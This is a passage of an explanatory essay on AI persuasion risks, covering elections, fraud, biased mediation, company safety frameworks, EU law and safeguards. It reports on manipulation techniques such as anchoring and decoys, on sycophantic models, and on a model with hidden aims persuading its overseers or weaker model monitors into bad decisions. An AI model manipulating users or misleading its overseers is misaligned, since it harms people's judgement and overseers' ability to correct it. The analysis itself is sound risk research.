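Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", but part of her reasoning has held up well. She expected persuasion to be easy to train because asking people whether they have changed their minds is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. At that rate, the conversations Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used to make a small open model much more persuasive would have cost about $190,000.

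She underestimated short conversations, which have since moved political opinions by around 10 points. But she distinguished beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they merely profess, and most of the later experiments measured opinions on a slider. She thought persuasion was perhaps a tenth as dangerous as alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend.

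### Elections and fraud

The worry about elections depends on four premises:

1. Models can change political opinions.
2. Campaigns or foreign governments can get enough voters to talk to them.
3. The change lasts until people vote.
4. Persuasion by the other side doesn't cancel it out.

The evidence is strong for the first premise but weak for the second, since the campaigns that texted voters in 2026 got only one or two conversations per hundred messages. The third depends on timing. Much of the effect on political opinions fades within a month, so a conversation in the last week of a campaign matters much more than one in the spring.

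The fourth premise is the most disputed, because both parties can use the same models. If one party moves a voter 6 points and the other moves her 6 points back, the campaigns have mostly wasted their money. The conspiracy experiments lend this objection some support, since GPT-4o was about equally good at arguing for and against a theory. However, the effects cancel out only if both sides argue equally well and reach the same people. In the American election experiment, the chatbot supporting Harris moved opposing voters further than the one supporting Trump did.

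Barnes also doubted that people would keep listening to both sides. If they feared manipulation by an opponent's AI, they might restrict themselves and their children to content that matched their own ideology. The two parties' gains could then cancel out in the national vote while voters moved further apart.

A fraudster can make money from a few victims, whereas changing an election requires many people to vote differently. If a fraudster sent 3 million messages, got 35,000 conversations and took £1,000 from one in every thousand people who replied, 35 people would lose that amount, although the average loss per recipient would be about a penny. Claude raised more money than professional canvassers, which makes such fraud more plausible, although the charity was real and the sums were tiny.

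### One model with many users

A company whose assistant millions of people already consult doesn't have to compete for their attention, and no rival is present to respond to what the assistant tells them. The company could therefore push all of them in the same direction. This would work only if the company could steer the model without users noticing and the steering changed what they believe or do.

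Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts supports both premises, but only for a close choice that the analysts had asked for help with. Kalla's covert chatbot argued against opinions people already held and had almost no effect. The owner of a popular model may therefore have more influence over a vote for an obscure local office than over views on a well-known policy.

Fading effects are less reassuring for a product that people use every day. Barnes pointed out that a persuader doesn't need to convince people permanently if they come back before the effect wears off. Kalla's result is some evidence that frequent contact isn't enough, but his chatbot could argue only when the policy came up.

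Someone other than the developer may be in control. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, an authoritarian state plays technology companies off against each other until they help it spread approved opinions through chatbot companions.

### Persuading the people in charge

Developers decide whether to release a model, what it can access and when to switch it off. If the model has aims they would reject, and they rely on its own account of its work, it might persuade them to make a bad decision.

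The experiments support the claim that models can persuade capable people, but a model's overseers have advantages that the paid participants lacked. Overseers can expect deception, consult colleagues, inspect records and take days to decide. Experience may also help, since the quiz takers followed Claude less often after they had resisted one of its wrong answers.

Persuasion experiments provide no evidence that a model has hidden aims, because researchers gave the models their goals. Showing that a model has hidden aims would require a different kind of evidence. Barnes thought that once AI can plan strategically, researchers should worry mainly about its aims, since manipulation would be only one of the ways it could gain power.

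Some overseers are models too. Huang and colleagues tested small or dated models and found that they were often easy to talk out of correct answers. This is a reason to test whether a model gives in to argument before letting it approve another model's actions.

### Losing the habit of judgement

People could also become worse at thinking for themselves without anyone intending it. Barnes traced this danger to training on simple customer feedback. If companies reward replies that users like, the models will learn to tell people what they want to hear. On a controversial question, the reply a user likes best may give a strong case for the user's view and a weak version of the opposing one, so someone who relied on such an assistant would rarely see a good objection.

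Two findings support the first steps of this argument. GPT-4o was sycophantic in the spoken conversations about feminism, and ChatGPT's election answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. But flattery didn't measurably increase how far opinions moved, and models in ordinary conversations encouraged reflection more often than models instructed to persuade.

The long-term part of the argument is speculative, because losing a skill takes years and the experiments lasted minutes or weeks. It is also hard to say what would count as a loss. People have long relied on doctors and newspapers, and a patient who follows good advice hasn't given up their judgement. A more useful test would be whether people notice when the advice gets worse.

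The opposite reaction could also be harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* considers a world in which taking arguments at face value is a security weakness. People might ignore the argument and ask only whether the speaker seems to be on their side. Public debate would then become less useful, even if no model had persuaded anyone.

### A mediator who favours one side

A biased mediator could do more harm than an open persuader, because people discount what a campaign tells them but expect a mediator to be neutral. The example of the two business partners dividing money and a title shows how little the mediator would have to do. If A takes the money and B takes the title, each gets 70 points. A mediator that favours A could instead propose that A take the money and a third of the title, which would give A 80 points and B about 47. This proposal is Pareto efficient and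 still leaves B better off than no deal. If the mediator never mentions the first option, B may gladly accept the second.

A VentureBeat article on manipulation research at Google DeepMind lists several techniques that a mediator could use here. The mediator could propose the 80–47 deal first, so that the partners treat it as the starting point. It could add a decoy, such as giving everything to A, to make that deal look moderate. It could also tell B about gaining two-thirds of the title instead of losing a third.

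The evidence that parties would miss a mediator's bias toward one side is indirect. The people whose opinions Bakker and colleagues secretly left out of a group statement still rated its quality about as highly as everyone else did. Tessler and colleagues' check on the Habermas Machine could rule out a large political bias but not a small one. Measures of agreement wouldn't catch the problem, since the disadvantaged party still agrees. A better test would run the same dispute twice, with the parties' names and roles reversed the second time. If the mediator is neutral, the advantage should switch sides as well.

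Negotiators can also openly use a model to favor their own side. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy, said at a conference that AI could draft a diplomatic agreement and then suggest how to make it better reflect Russia's position. UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* reports that he uses AI this way for the talks on Ukraine, but the Romanian news site Gândul reports that he did not specify whether he had used it in those negotiations.

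Asking an adviser to strengthen your side of a draft is not deceptive, but it becomes dangerous if the draft is later presented in negotiations as neutral. Gândul cites a Reuters report that Russians had written the document behind the American 28-point peace plan of 2025, which European leaders thought favoured Moscow. That required no AI, but a model could make such a draft look more balanced than it is.

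### The same skill for true and false beliefs

A ban on persuasive ability would remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. A model that can identify and answer someone's reason for believing a conspiracy theory can also find the doubt that would lead someone into one. The conspiracy experiments showed this directly, and Simon makes the same point about everyday uses, noting that a persuasive model might help people quit smoking or talk them into joining a cult.

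A regulator also cannot simply permit rational persuasion and ban manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) argues that there may be no clear line between them, for example when a speaker selects facts to support a case.

Systems that correct false beliefs can also become dangerous. In one of Barnes's scenarios, technology companies respond to public pressure by building programs that reply to misinformation, then improve the programs by measuring how many people change their minds. This closely resembles training a persuader, with experts and authorities choosing what people should believe, so the corrections are only as good as those choices.

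### Company thresholds and European law

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for dealing with severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

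OpenAI's best argument rests on the last criterion, because persuasion usually works slowly and its effects often fade. An anonymous AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the decision was reasonable and that the risk was hard to evaluate before release. But a persuaded voter may change her mind back only after the election, when it is too late to change her vote. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI is considering only ordinary, reversible harms. The old framework's highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which would be a different kind of danger.

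OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but it sets capability tiers only for the other three. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but because of a model's hacking ability.

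Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then have to assess its safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

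The threshold is also exploratory and doesn't define "substantially" with a number. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another, so a model might pass in one area and fail in another. Google also classes manipulation as misuse by people, so a model that tried to persuade its own overseers would fall under the framework's separate section on misalignment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the whole policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

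The European Union's AI Act goes further than either company by banning some manipulation. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the system must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

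A chatbot that tricks a lonely person out of their savings could meet all these conditions, while one that uses accurate but one-sided facts to argue for a candidate probably wouldn't. Even if a chatbot were deceptive, it would be hard to prove that it changed a particular person's decision, because experiments can establish only average effects.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers earlier stages of the process. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories with the most capable models must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the code can leave them considerable discretion in practice. OpenAI presents its framework as a summary of its compliance with the code, although the framework has no tiers for manipulation.

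### How well the safeguards work

Labels on AI-written text seem to do little against persuasion. In a PNAS Nexus study, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments on policies such as geoengineering and drug imports. Some texts were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, 92% of participants believed the label they saw, yet the texts moved opinion by nearly 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. People still have good reason to want to know who wrote a text.

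Telling people what the model is trying to achieve looks more promising, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent weakened a chatbot's effect. A label naming the writer doesn't reveal that intent. But fraudsters won't disclose their goals, so this safeguard mainly works for companies and campaigns that obey the rules.

Of the proposed safeguards, requiring models to be accurate has the best experimental support. In the conspiracy experiments, this requirement weakened GPT-4o's case for the theories much more than its case against them. Barnes had proposed training models for truthfulness instead of a particular set of values. An accuracy requirement is likely to help less on ordinary political questions, where a model can mislead people with true but selective facts. It would still limit false claims, which the most persuasive models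 tend to make more often.

Refusals are less dependable, because they vary so much between models. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both empathetic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and anyone can train an open model. A model also can't sensibly refuse every request for political arguments, because political argument is a normal part of democratic life.

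Audits can check whether a model follows its developer's rules. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that OpenAI's rules now include an example in which a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give him a balanced answer rather than one slanted toward Democrats. The Princeton audit shows that outsiders can measure this kind of slant even when it is small.

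Influence is harder to audit because, in Shen and colleagues' study, a model judge's scores for manipulative tactics were almost unrelated to real changes of mind. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on monitoring after release, at least if the monitors only read conversations. Investigators can still find a coordinated network of fake accounts without knowing whether it persuaded anyone, but the moderators of ChangeMyView missed one for months.

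Limits on personal data would probably reduce political persuasion only slightly, because personal details added little in the largest experiments. The limits would be more useful against fraud and exploitation. For example, a betting company couldn't target lonely customers with midnight offers if it didn't know which customers were lonely.
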